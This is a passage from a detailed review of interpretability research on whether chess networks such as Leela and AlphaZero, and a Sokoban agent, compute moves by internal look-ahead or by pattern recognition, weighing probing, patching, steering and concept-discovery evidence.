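Deeper mates were harder on these puzzles, as they would be for a program that searches. p.b.'s opposite result may therefore reflect how people compose problems more than how Leela chooses moves. But that deeper mates were harder doesn't establish search either, because longer patterns have more conditions and each pattern appears less often in training.

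The winning estimates are stronger evidence for p.b.'s argument, although a missed first move doesn't always mean that Leela missed the line. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles that Leela solved in a middle layer but not in its final output. In 97% of these, its value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. Some of the problems that p.b. counted as missed may have been like these, which would make the solved and missed groups look more alike.

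p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success on puzzles, but acknowledged that the results also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, but not that one set of unusual problems could settle the matter. The test makes it unlikely that Leela has a general search that reliably solves unfamiliar problems and informs its estimate of who is winning. It leaves room for short, specialized look-ahead in the kinds of tactics that arise in real games, which is all that Jenner and colleagues had claimed.

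## What concept probes find in AlphaZero

In p.b.'s explanation of the knight sacrifice, the network recognizes conditions such as a trapped king and a reachable file, which human players would describe in much the same way. AlphaZero is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess without seeing any human games, so any human concept in its activations must have come from playing itself.

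### Reading human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network without its search. Their team included former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They defined a concept as any function $c$ that assigns a number to a position. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each color of square, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" scores how freely the pieces can move.

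The researchers wrote 116 of these functions and took others from Stockfish 8. They needed an old version because its evaluation was still a formula written by people, with separate terms for features such as material, king safety and threats. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Stockfish has relied mainly on a small neural network since 2020.

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games, computed every concept for them and trained probes to predict the results from AlphaZero's activations. If $z_0$ is the input position and $z_d$ the activations after block $d$ of the network's 20 blocks of layers, the probe's weights are

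$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; L\big(g_w(z_d),\, c(z_0)\big) + \lambda |w|$$

Here $g_w(z_d)$ is the probe's prediction and $L$ is its squared error. The term $\lambda |w|$ pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses few activations. For numerical concepts, the probe's score is the share of the variation it predicts in new positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is its accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives zero.

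The team trained a separate probe for every block at many points in AlphaZero's million training steps, then charted when in training and at which block each concept became readable. The charts include two baselines, the board itself (block zero) and a network with random weights (step zero).

In many of the charts, scores stay low in every block until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise from block to block through the first ten and stay level through the rest. The researchers infer that the later blocks either select a move or compute something that wasn't on their list of concepts.

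A longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that the network learned about material before king safety. Kramnik reached the same conclusion by studying games between successive versions of the network. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 mainly because it valued the pieces more accurately, and the next improvement came from evaluating king safety better.

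Opening play changed fastest between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, roughly when the basic concepts became readable. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network had to represent material and mobility before it could tell good openings from bad. Early human players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn and only later broadened their choices, whereas AlphaZero tried almost every opening move at first and then narrowed its choices. Separate training runs didn't all end up favoring the same openings.

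McGrath and colleagues measured these opening preferences in the policy network's output, before any search. AlphaZero's openings are thus the stored results of earlier searches. Chassy and Gobet said the same of human openings, but AlphaZero's network learned its openings from its own games.

### Concepts that fade or never appear

Some concepts, including several about pawns, never became easy to predict from AlphaZero's activations. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict early in training, then harder as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later blocks after about 100,000 steps.

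A low score may mean that the network doesn't compute the concept, or that it encodes the concept in a way a linear probe can't read. For threats, another possible cause is that AlphaZero plays too well to need Stockfish's definition, a hand-written formula that gives a fixed bonus for attacking a piece, whether or not the attack leads to anything.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that concepts faded more severely in the DeepMind transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to imitate Stockfish. Probes for concepts such as control of the center were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. A more mundane explanation is that this network's last layers only have to predict Stockfish's estimate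 for one move, and can discard information that no longer affects that prediction.

They also had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, and found that the probes detected concepts 10% to 20% less well in these positions. They conclude that the network depends on memorized patterns. The recognition view predicts this drop, but the probes may cause part of it, because they can fail on unfamiliar positions even when the network handles them well.

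Sandmann and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring which concepts Leela's layers favor. They use the logit lens to get move probabilities $p_l(a \mid s)$ from layer $l$ and calculate how much the layer's moves would change a concept on average:

$$\sum_a p_l(a \mid s)\,\big[c(s_a) - c(s)\big]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. If a layer gives 70% to winning a pawn and 30% to a quiet move, its preference for material is +0.7 pawns. This connects the concept to a choice, which a probe doesn't do. It still doesn't show that the layer chose the move for the sake of the pawn.

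Ablation can get closer than probing to the cause of a network's behavior. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's study of a single attention head in Maia-3, a small network that imitates human players. The head has a distinctive role in suppressing aimless knight moves.

### Concepts that contain some of the future

A knight move is aimless if it leads to nothing useful, and many ordinary chess concepts also depend on what happens later. The table shows how far ahead one would have to look to compute some of the quantities in these studies directly from the rules.

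| Quantity | Question it answers | Plies ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop pair | Does the player to move have bishops on both colors? | 0 |
| Queen capture | Can the player to move take the opponent's queen? | 1 |
| Mate threat | Could the opponent give mate, if the player to move did nothing about it? | 2 |
| Follow-up square | Where does the solver's second move land in the best line? | 3 |
| Expected result | Who is likely to win? | To the end of the game |

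Only the bishop pair can be identified without considering future moves. A mate threat exists if the opponent has a move that would give mate, so a conventional program can find one with a tiny search that tries each of the opponent's moves. A network might do something equivalent in parallel, or it might have learned which arrangements of pieces around a king tend to be fatal. A probe would detect "mate threat" in the activations in either case, so finding such a concept doesn't show that the network merely recognizes patterns.

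AlphaZero's training explains why it would acquire concepts like these. Its policy learns to imitate a search, so detecting any feature of the board that helps predict the search's result lowers the training loss. For example, an attacked queen is usually captured a move or two later, so a network that detects the attack can respond to the likely capture without calculating the moves that lead to it.

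McGrath and colleagues found such a case among their probes' mistakes. They trained a probe to predict Stockfish's total score for a position, which is calculated without playing out any moves, and then examined the largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish's formula still counted the queen, while AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected its loss. The probe's predictions were therefore better judgments of these positions than the scores it was trained to predict.

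The preprint calls this evidence of at least a single-move look-ahead. That reading is reasonable, but a network that had learned to discount attacked queens would produce the same errors. Look-ahead also requires the network to use the information in choosing a move, which the probe doesn't show.

The same caution applies to probes for future moves. Bush and colleagues could read a Sokoban agent's planned route with a probe, but the probe's accuracy didn't show whether the agent had chosen the route by comparing it with others or had used the first one it generated.

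### Finding concepts without human names

All of these studies start from concepts people had already defined. A forum post on the preprint, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, raised the worry that this approach won't extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can write the concepts down as code. The approach also can't find anything AlphaZero has learned that humans don't know.

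Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such knowledge by using AlphaZero's search in place of human labels. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and look for it as a direction in the network's activations. For each position, their method pairs the line of play that the search selects with a rejected line that has a clearly lower value or far fewer visits. It skips the pair if the two lines score about the same, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

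The network evaluates every position along both lines. Write $z_t^+$ for its activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those at step $t$ of the rejected one. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for every } t$$

The constraints require the concept to be more present throughout the preferred line. Minimizing the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, limits the vector to a few neurons. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

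A toy version with three neurons and two steps shows what the optimization does.

| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, step 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected line, step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so we ask for a margin of at least 1. The smallest vector that achieves this is (1, 0, 0), which uses only neuron 1. Suppose the search also rejected a second line, with activations of 2, 0 and 0.5 at step 1. Neuron 1 can't separate that line from the preferred one, and the solution becomes (1, 1, 0). Schut and colleagues add rejected lines, including some that leave the preferred line only after a few moves, to rule out vectors that fit by accident.

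Most of the vectors the researchers found were useless, so they used two filters to remove them. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. The researchers collected prototypes, positions where AlphaZero's preferred line fits the concept, and used some to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in such positions. The concept passed if this version then improved on its other prototypes. This filter rejected 97.6% of the candidates.

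The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more closely than those from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original vectors. "Novel" means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might still find the idea familiar.

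The revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), illustrates one surviving concept with a position where White's queen and rooks are massed against a weakened king. Most players would capture on h5 and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers hesitate to name the concept but describe it roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board.

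These vectors come from search, but they are weak evidence of search inside the network. AlphaZero's external search program had already reached every position on both lines before the network evaluated it. A vector that separates the lines therefore shows that the network responds differently to good and bad positions it is given, not that it could foresee them from the starting position. The teaching test is more informative because the earlier network had to choose the right move from the starting position. That network could apparently learn part of a long plan as intuition, from examples alone.

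### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first chose moves in prototype positions, then studied examples with AlphaZero's moves, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The last column below gives the counts that fit the reported percentages.

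| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Probable number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from about 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. But the third player solved only two more puzzles, and the fourth only one more. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and in the 2025 version they say only that the results suggest an improvement.

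Even if the gain is real, the players may not have learned the particular concepts. The study had no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may just have been easier. The players may also have picked up a more general lesson, that in these puzzles the natural attacking move is usually wrong and a strange quiet one is worth considering. Testing some players on concepts they hadn't studied would help separate these explanations.

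The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. Schut and colleagues found that the plans often combined familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They conjecture that experience biases humans toward considering certain concepts in certain positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't share this bias. If so, the grandmasters may have already had the necessary concepts but not thought to apply them. The examples could then have helped by adding a new pattern to recognize, or by prompting the players to calculate a move they would otherwise have dismissed. The scores fit both explanations, so the researchers would have needed think-aloud transcripts or strict time limits to tell them apart.

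## The case that networks mix the two

A network could combine recognition with calculation, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves do. The question of whether it searches or recognizes would then have no yes-or-no answer. Jenner and p.b. both allowed for such a mixture in Leela, but they disagreed about whether there is a boundary between the two methods.

### A spectrum or a turning point

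In the comments on the post about Jenner and colleagues' study, Jenner used the knight sacrifice on g6 to argue that no line separates recognition from look-ahead. A network could learn the sacrifice for exactly those squares. A slightly more general version of the same mechanism would also cover the mirror image, where the king stands on a8. The network could then learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture and so doesn't really protect g6, which would help it with captures on g6 by other pieces. Each step replaces stored detail with a more general rule, so the shift towards look-ahead is gradual.

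Jenner's spectrum runs from a look-up table, which stores a move for every position, to brute-force tree search with no rules of thumb. He places Leela far from both ends but finds it hard to be more exact. Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position, so Leela may not have a single place on the spectrum.

p.b. expects a turning point somewhere along the way. A network that relies on recognition improves by storing more patterns, whereas a search algorithm needs few. If training pushed a network toward search, the network should at some point start to shed stored knowledge. p.b. notes that this happens in toy tasks during grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has mastered its training examples, and doubts that it happens in Leela. Jenner agrees that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. But he sees no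 special turning point, because a network stores less as soon as it moves away from the look-up table.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) traces this process in a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000, it built a general method while its loss on new examples stayed flat. Weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, then removed the memorized answers, and the loss on new examples fell sharply, which is p.b.'s turning point. But for thousands of epochs before that, the network had contained both the memorized answers and much of the general method, and its performance on new examples did not reveal that the general method was there.

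p.b.'s criterion is too strict for chess. In this task, the memorized sums became useless once the general method could solve every case. Looking a few plies ahead can't make chess knowledge useless in the same way, because the network still has to choose which moves to follow and judge the positions where the line stops. AlphaZero has a complete search algorithm in an external program and still relies on a large network to do both.

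The turning point may also be hard to observe. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports "fake grokking", in which a network's performance improves as it does in grokking, but no general circuit has formed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same method for modular addition in circuits that ranged from concentrated to spread over nearly the whole network, depending on the learning rule. A network can therefore run an algorithm without confining it to a small circuit.

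### How a network computes and what it computes

Millidge and colleagues classify algorithms along two dimensions, whereas Jenner places every network on a single spectrum. The rows below show how an algorithm computes its answer ("iterative" means it works out the answer afresh for each case), and the columns show what it produces.

| | Policy: a rule for single actions | Plan: a sequence of actions |
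|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Some control methods, which fit a rule of action to the current situation | Trajectory optimization, which repeatedly improves a sequence of actions |
| Amortized | Most model-free learning, including policy gradients and Q-learning | No standard algorithm |

This helps explain why Jenner and p.b. could disagree about the same results. The experiments on Leela mainly concern the columns, since they show that the network represents moves beyond the present one. p.b.'s objection concerns the rows, or how the network arrived at those moves. Both could be right if Leela has learned amortized plans, in which a familiar kind of position triggers the knight sacrifice, the pawn's capture and the rook mate together.

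A system can also combine search with learned intuition. The Sokoban network plans iteratively, repeatedly extending and correcting its routes, but each correction is a learned, automatic response.

### Correct moves that disappear before the output

The strongest evidence for a mixture comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who found that look-ahead and learned preferences conflict inside Leela. Their tournament ratings for each of layers 0 to 14 show where in the network Leela's strength develops.

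| Layer that chooses the moves | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 8 | 1030 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (normal output) | 2268 |

Strength hardly changes in the middle of the network, and more than two-thirds of the total gain comes in the last three layers. The ranking of candidate moves also changes between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, a knight sacrifice that leads to mate ranks first at layer 6. At layers 9 and 10, a check that gives away the queen for nothing ranks first instead, perhaps because the network has learned that queen checks are often important. By the end of the network, the sacrifice has a probability of 87.5%.

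In the 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", Leela ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Some of these moves are immediate checkmates. A puzzle counts if any one intermediate layer gets it right, so a few may be included by chance because a layer is erratic. But in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first at layer 13, one step before the output. Other Leela networks also lose correct solutions this way.

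The logit lens can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in two small language models, the logit lens often just returned the input word. The paper's own lens learns a translation for each layer, but it is trained to match the final output. Sandmann and colleagues rejected it because they were looking for disagreement with that output.

To find out whether look-ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles, they repeated Jenner and colleagues' patching, ablation and probing experiments. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the follow-up square weakened the network's preference for the right move more than 95% of the same patches on random squares did. By this measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. Probes predicted the follow-up square with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten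 puzzles, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The researchers also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link from the follow-up square in head L12H12 removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also cutting a second link, which partly backs up the first, raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control cut. These are lower bounds, because the information may also take other paths, but in many of the puzzles the intermediate layers might have found the move by recognition. The researchers conclude that Leela computes the solution by look-ahead and then fails to use it. This conclusion is well supported for a large minority of the puzzles and only plausible for the rest.

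### A late preference for safe moves

The last layers turn Leela away from these solutions. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts each layer's preferred moves would improve. The early and middle layers favored moves that made threats and attacked the enemy king. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The forgotten puzzles fit this shift. In 98.3% of them, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the final output replaces it with a quiet move.

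The researchers then steered Leela away from safe play. They calculated which change in the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers hadn't used the forgotten puzzles to choose the setting, and with it Leela solved 71.7% of them. Pushing the activations in random directions helped far less.

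With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering must do more than release hidden answers. Puzzle solutions are mostly forcing moves, so a general bias toward forcing moves would also raise the score. The researchers checked this by measuring how closely each concept tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Steering worked somewhat better with concepts that tracked these more closely, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts.

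A push at layer 2, which worked almost as well, gives further support. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, about three-quarters of the right move's gain appeared only in the final layer, so the push apparently weakened the late override and did little to improve the solution beforehand. Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified the exact mechanism of the override.

### What the value output knows

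Leela's value output favors the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but that comparison uses positions where the move has already been played. It therefore doesn't show that one half of the network has the answer beforehand and the other half fails to use it. In the puzzle position itself, the value output gives an average winning chance of 21.6% and a losing chance of 36.3%. After the right move, the winning chance rises to 75.6%.

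The low first estimate largely follows from the policy. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives move $a$ and $V(s_a)$ is the winning chance after it, a consistent network should satisfy

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V(s_a)$$

For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The policy gives the correct move a probability of 16.9%, and that move wins about 76% of the time, so it contributes roughly 13 of the 23 percentage points. The value output therefore reflects how likely the policy is to play the correct move, and it can stay low even when an intermediate layer has ranked that move first.

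This weakens p.b.'s argument from the composed problems, where Leela's winning estimate averaged only about 40% even when it chose the right move. A move can rank first with well under half of the total probability, and the estimate would then be modest whether or not look-ahead had found the move.

### Why training on search produces both

Leela's training encourages both look-ahead and rules of thumb. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a similar method for Hex, a game where players try to connect opposite sides of a board. After learning from searches of about 400,000 positions, the paper's network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, which used 10,000 simulations per move.

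A network trained to imitate a search can lower its loss both by computing part of a line of moves and by learning which moves are usually good. These two methods can lead to different moves, and if the look-ahead is unreliable, the network sometimes does better on average by ignoring it.

Suppose that in a certain type of position a sacrifice wins 5% of the time and a quiet move is better otherwise. The network's look-ahead signals a win in 90% of the positions where the sacrifice works, and wrongly in 10% of those where it doesn't. When the signal appears, the chance that the sacrifice works is

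$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

A network with no other information should give the sacrifice about 32% and play the quiet move. It would then fail every puzzle in a collection where the sacrifice always works. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how sensible training could produce an override that looks foolish in puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues checked that the training objective did not favor the wrong moves. They ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the network would have learned to play the solutions if these positions had occurred in training. The final layer helps on other puzzles, and without it Leela would fail 23.3% of those it normally solves. With external search, the full engine solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles after examining up to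 eight positions and 92.0% after up to 128.

### Does a mixture predict anything?

The claim that a network mixes search and recognition predicts almost nothing by itself, because nearly any result would fit some mixture. It becomes testable once it specifies when each one determines the network's action.

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, built an agent with such a rule. A learned policy makes a first guess at a sequence of actions, and planning then refines it. This resembles how the fire commanders recognized a plausible action and then checked it by imagining the result. In a task where the agent had to pass through a small hole in a wall, planning determined the actions early in training, when the guesses were uncertain, and had almost no effect by the end. An agent that mixes the two this way should plan more in unfamiliar situations. Leela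 can't follow the rule fully, because its forward pass is the same length however uncertain the network is.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* indirectly tests whether greater skill comes from looking further ahead. It uses Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a rating the user can set without changing any weights. As Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, one shallow attention head kept a roughly constant influence while deeper heads gained influence. For knight forks, the average depth of the heads that mattered rose by 0.88 layers. If the deeper heads were adding steps of look-ahead, the shift should be larger for longer mates. But relative to other moves in the same positions, the shifts for mates in one, two and three were similar, at 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers. The added depth seems to serve specialized tactics more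 than longer calculation, at least in a network trained to play like people.

Sandmann and colleagues' results suggest a more successful rule for Leela, in which late layers favor safe moves over solutions found in earlier layers. If this rule is right, weakening the preference for safety should recover lost solutions, and it did. Leela should also miss sound sacrifices more often than it plays unsound ones. Puzzles can't test that, because their forcing moves nearly always work.

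The middle layers might instead store attacking patterns and the late layers safe ones, so that two kinds of recognition compete without any look-ahead. The steering results and the layer-by-layer ratings fit that account equally well. The results of cutting attention links fit it less well, because they tie the intermediate solution to the square of a future move. But an amortized plan would also contain that square, so these results support a mixture of look-ahead and learned preference without showing that Leela compares alternative lines.

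## Which tests can tell search from recognition

Researchers would expect to find future moves in a chess network's activations whether it looks ahead, recognizes patterns or does both. The three views differ on whether the network compares several lines of play, whether extra computation improves its choices, whether its skill carries over to unfamiliar problems, and whether its internal plan determines what it does.

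### Does the network compare several lines?

A network that searches should represent at least two lines of play and choose the one that ends better, whereas one that relies on recognition might represent several familiar lines without comparing where they lead. A mixed network might compare lines only in some kinds of position. Jenner and colleagues had tested single lines, so Cruz extended their experiments on Leela to longer lines and to positions with two good moves.

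Cruz found that Leela uses information about positions up to seven plies ahead (four moves by the solver and three by the opponent). In most groups of five-ply puzzles, patching the square of the fifth ply made the correct first move less likely. At seven plies the effect was small, and a probe for the last square did only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random weights. Seven plies therefore seems close to the limit of Leela's lookahead, even in puzzles chosen for their forced lines.

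How much a future square matters depends on where the two moves before it land. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece the solver has just moved and the solver then plays elsewhere, less when all three moves land on different squares, and least when the solver captures on the square of the opponent's reply. The order is the same for the third and fifth plies and roughly the same for the seventh. Head L12H12, which links the third ply to the first, also links the fifth ply to the first in some puzzles.

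This regularity is evidence against the combinations being stored separately. But one group of five-ply puzzles is an exception, and p.b.'s point that patterns can share components applies here too. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

To look for signs that Leela compares lines of play, Cruz needed puzzles with two competing lines, and found only about 600 among four million on Lichess. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in both lines at least 70%. The two first moves and the two follow-ups had to land on four different squares. In these puzzles, patching the square of one first move made Leela favor the other. This was expected because the network computes a move's score partly from its target square. However, patching the square of one line's follow-up often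 made Leela favor the other line's first move too, even though no piece would reach the patched square until the third ply.

Part of this effect arises because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the other moves' probabilities. Suppose Leela gives two moves 45% each and the remaining moves 10% together. If patching lowers the second move's score by one unit before the softmax, its probability falls to 23% and the first move's rises to 63%, even though the first move's score hasn't changed.

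The result still shows that each candidate's score depends on its own follow-up, and Leela's output then ranks the scores, which is comparison in a minimal sense. But two stored patterns, each checking its own squares, would behave the same way. L12H12 also handled the two lines separately, with little sign of information passing between them. The effects were strongest in the groups of puzzles where this head matters most, as one would expect if Leela weighs possible futures in only some kinds of tactic. However, the four groups that Cruz charted were small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

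To study this question in a newer Leela network, Lin and colleagues trained a sparse stand-in for each layer, which approximates the layer's output with a small number of active features. They then switched off one feature at a time and measured how the probability of a given move changed. They call the features with the largest effects, together with the influences between them, the move's reasoning pathway.

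In the main example, White's queen can give mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7. White's bishop on d3 guards the square, and Black's rook can't defend it because a knight is in the way. Leela nevertheless assigns the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a more conservative pawn capture on g7.

Leela had represented the facts that made the mate possible. Three features carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and reversing their contribution cut the mate's probability to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that the black rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, so that the pawn there appeared protected, the probability fell to 9.3%.

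They then removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, and in a separate test switched off the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the pawn's feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A program that tried each of White's moves would find the mate with or without the pawn. Lin and colleagues suggest that Leela overrates defense, so moving White's queen seems less urgent because the g2 pawn protects it. Their test supports only a small part of this explanation. Pushing down the feature for a queen exchange, which tracks whether the queen is protected, raised the mate's probability by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn raised it by 63 points. Whatever the full cause, the example counts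 strongly against a reliable search inside this network, even one ply deep.

Across many positions, the pathways for Leela's two favorite moves had little in common. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number they shared by the number of distinct features in both sets. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two sets, the overlap is

$$\frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

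The overlap between rival pathways averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. Where Leela clearly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63%, or about three features. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the rival pathway by only 1.8%.

Leela therefore seems to work on rival moves largely in parallel. A search could work this way, with one branch for each candidate move and a comparison at the end. But Leela's output stage also tends to separate the moves, because it scores each one from the squares where the piece starts and lands. Overlap between the pathways rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Recognition based on separate stored patterns would produce equally separate pathways, so this measurement hardly favors either view.

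A sharper experiment would change only what one line of play wins at the end, for example a pawn in one version of a position and a rook in another. A network that searches should switch lines whenever the other line wins more, while one that relies on recognition should do so reliably only in combinations that its training covered.

### Does more thinking help?

With more time, a search can look further ahead and correct mistakes, whereas a stored answer is ready at once. Guez and colleagues used this difference to test their Sokoban agent, the DRC. At the start of a level, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps while its network kept running on the same picture of the board. Its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve, so having a memory isn't enough to benefit from extra time.

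In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% with six extra steps, and a slight decline beyond 16 steps. Bush and colleagues' agent also solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five extra steps.

The extra steps mainly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only when given six extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one such level, it blocked one box's route while pushing another, but with the extra steps it placed the boxes in an order that left room for both. Probes showed that the plan grew longer and more accurate during the extra steps.

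The network makes nine layer updates before an ordinary first move, enough for information to cross the eight-square board even though most of it travels only one square per update. Recognition might need those updates too, but further gains after them are hard to explain by information still spreading across the board, and they fit a network that is still building its route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels needing more extra steps tended to have longer solutions. The steps did not track the workload of a standard search algorithm, so the agent apparently uses the time more to complete and repair a plan than to compare many.

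It also takes extra time without being made to. Sometimes the agent walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step costs it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Several results suggest that the agent circles in order to keep computing:

- Six forced steps of standing still removed about 75% of the early cycles.
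- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- On hard levels, the probe's score for the plan was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar moments outside cycles. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.
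- Agents trained with a cheaper option to wait used it more often, while the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

Some cycles are probably accidents, since the agents that could wait with little penalty still occasionally walked in circles. The habit could itself come from recognition. The agent may have learned to make a harmless move when it recognizes certain unfinished plans, and its network then continues planning while it walks. A mixed view predicts that a learned reflex determines when the agent plans in this way.

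The benefit of extra steps appeared within the first 70 million of about two billion training steps, then shrank on medium levels but held up on hard ones. Training may have turned more of the medium solutions into intuition. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect instead that the agent learned to decide for itself when to pause, so forced pauses would help less.

Researchers can't run this test on a network of fixed depth. Leela keeps nothing from one forward pass to the next, so running it again on the same position gives the same answer. Repeating a layer would feed the next one activations unlike those it received in training, so a failure would be weak evidence about planning. The same limit applies to the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on Sokoban. They could decode a long plan from it, but the plan did not improve as the level went on, because the network computed it from scratch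 at every step.

Sandmann and colleagues read out Leela's answer from its earlier layers. This resembles giving Leela less time, but successive layers have different weights and may do different jobs, so a later layer doesn't simply continue the same calculation. They found almost no correlation between the middle layers' ranking of the legal moves and the final ranking. A search interrupted halfway would normally have a rough version of its final answer, so stopping Leela halfway isn't much like interrupting a search.

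### Does the skill carry over to unfamiliar problems?

A general search should work on any problem with the same rules, provided the network can evaluate the positions at the end of each line it searches. Recognition should fail on problems that lack familiar patterns. If a network uses both, its skill should transfer partly to unfamiliar problems, and more to those that depend on planning than to those that depend on stored judgments.

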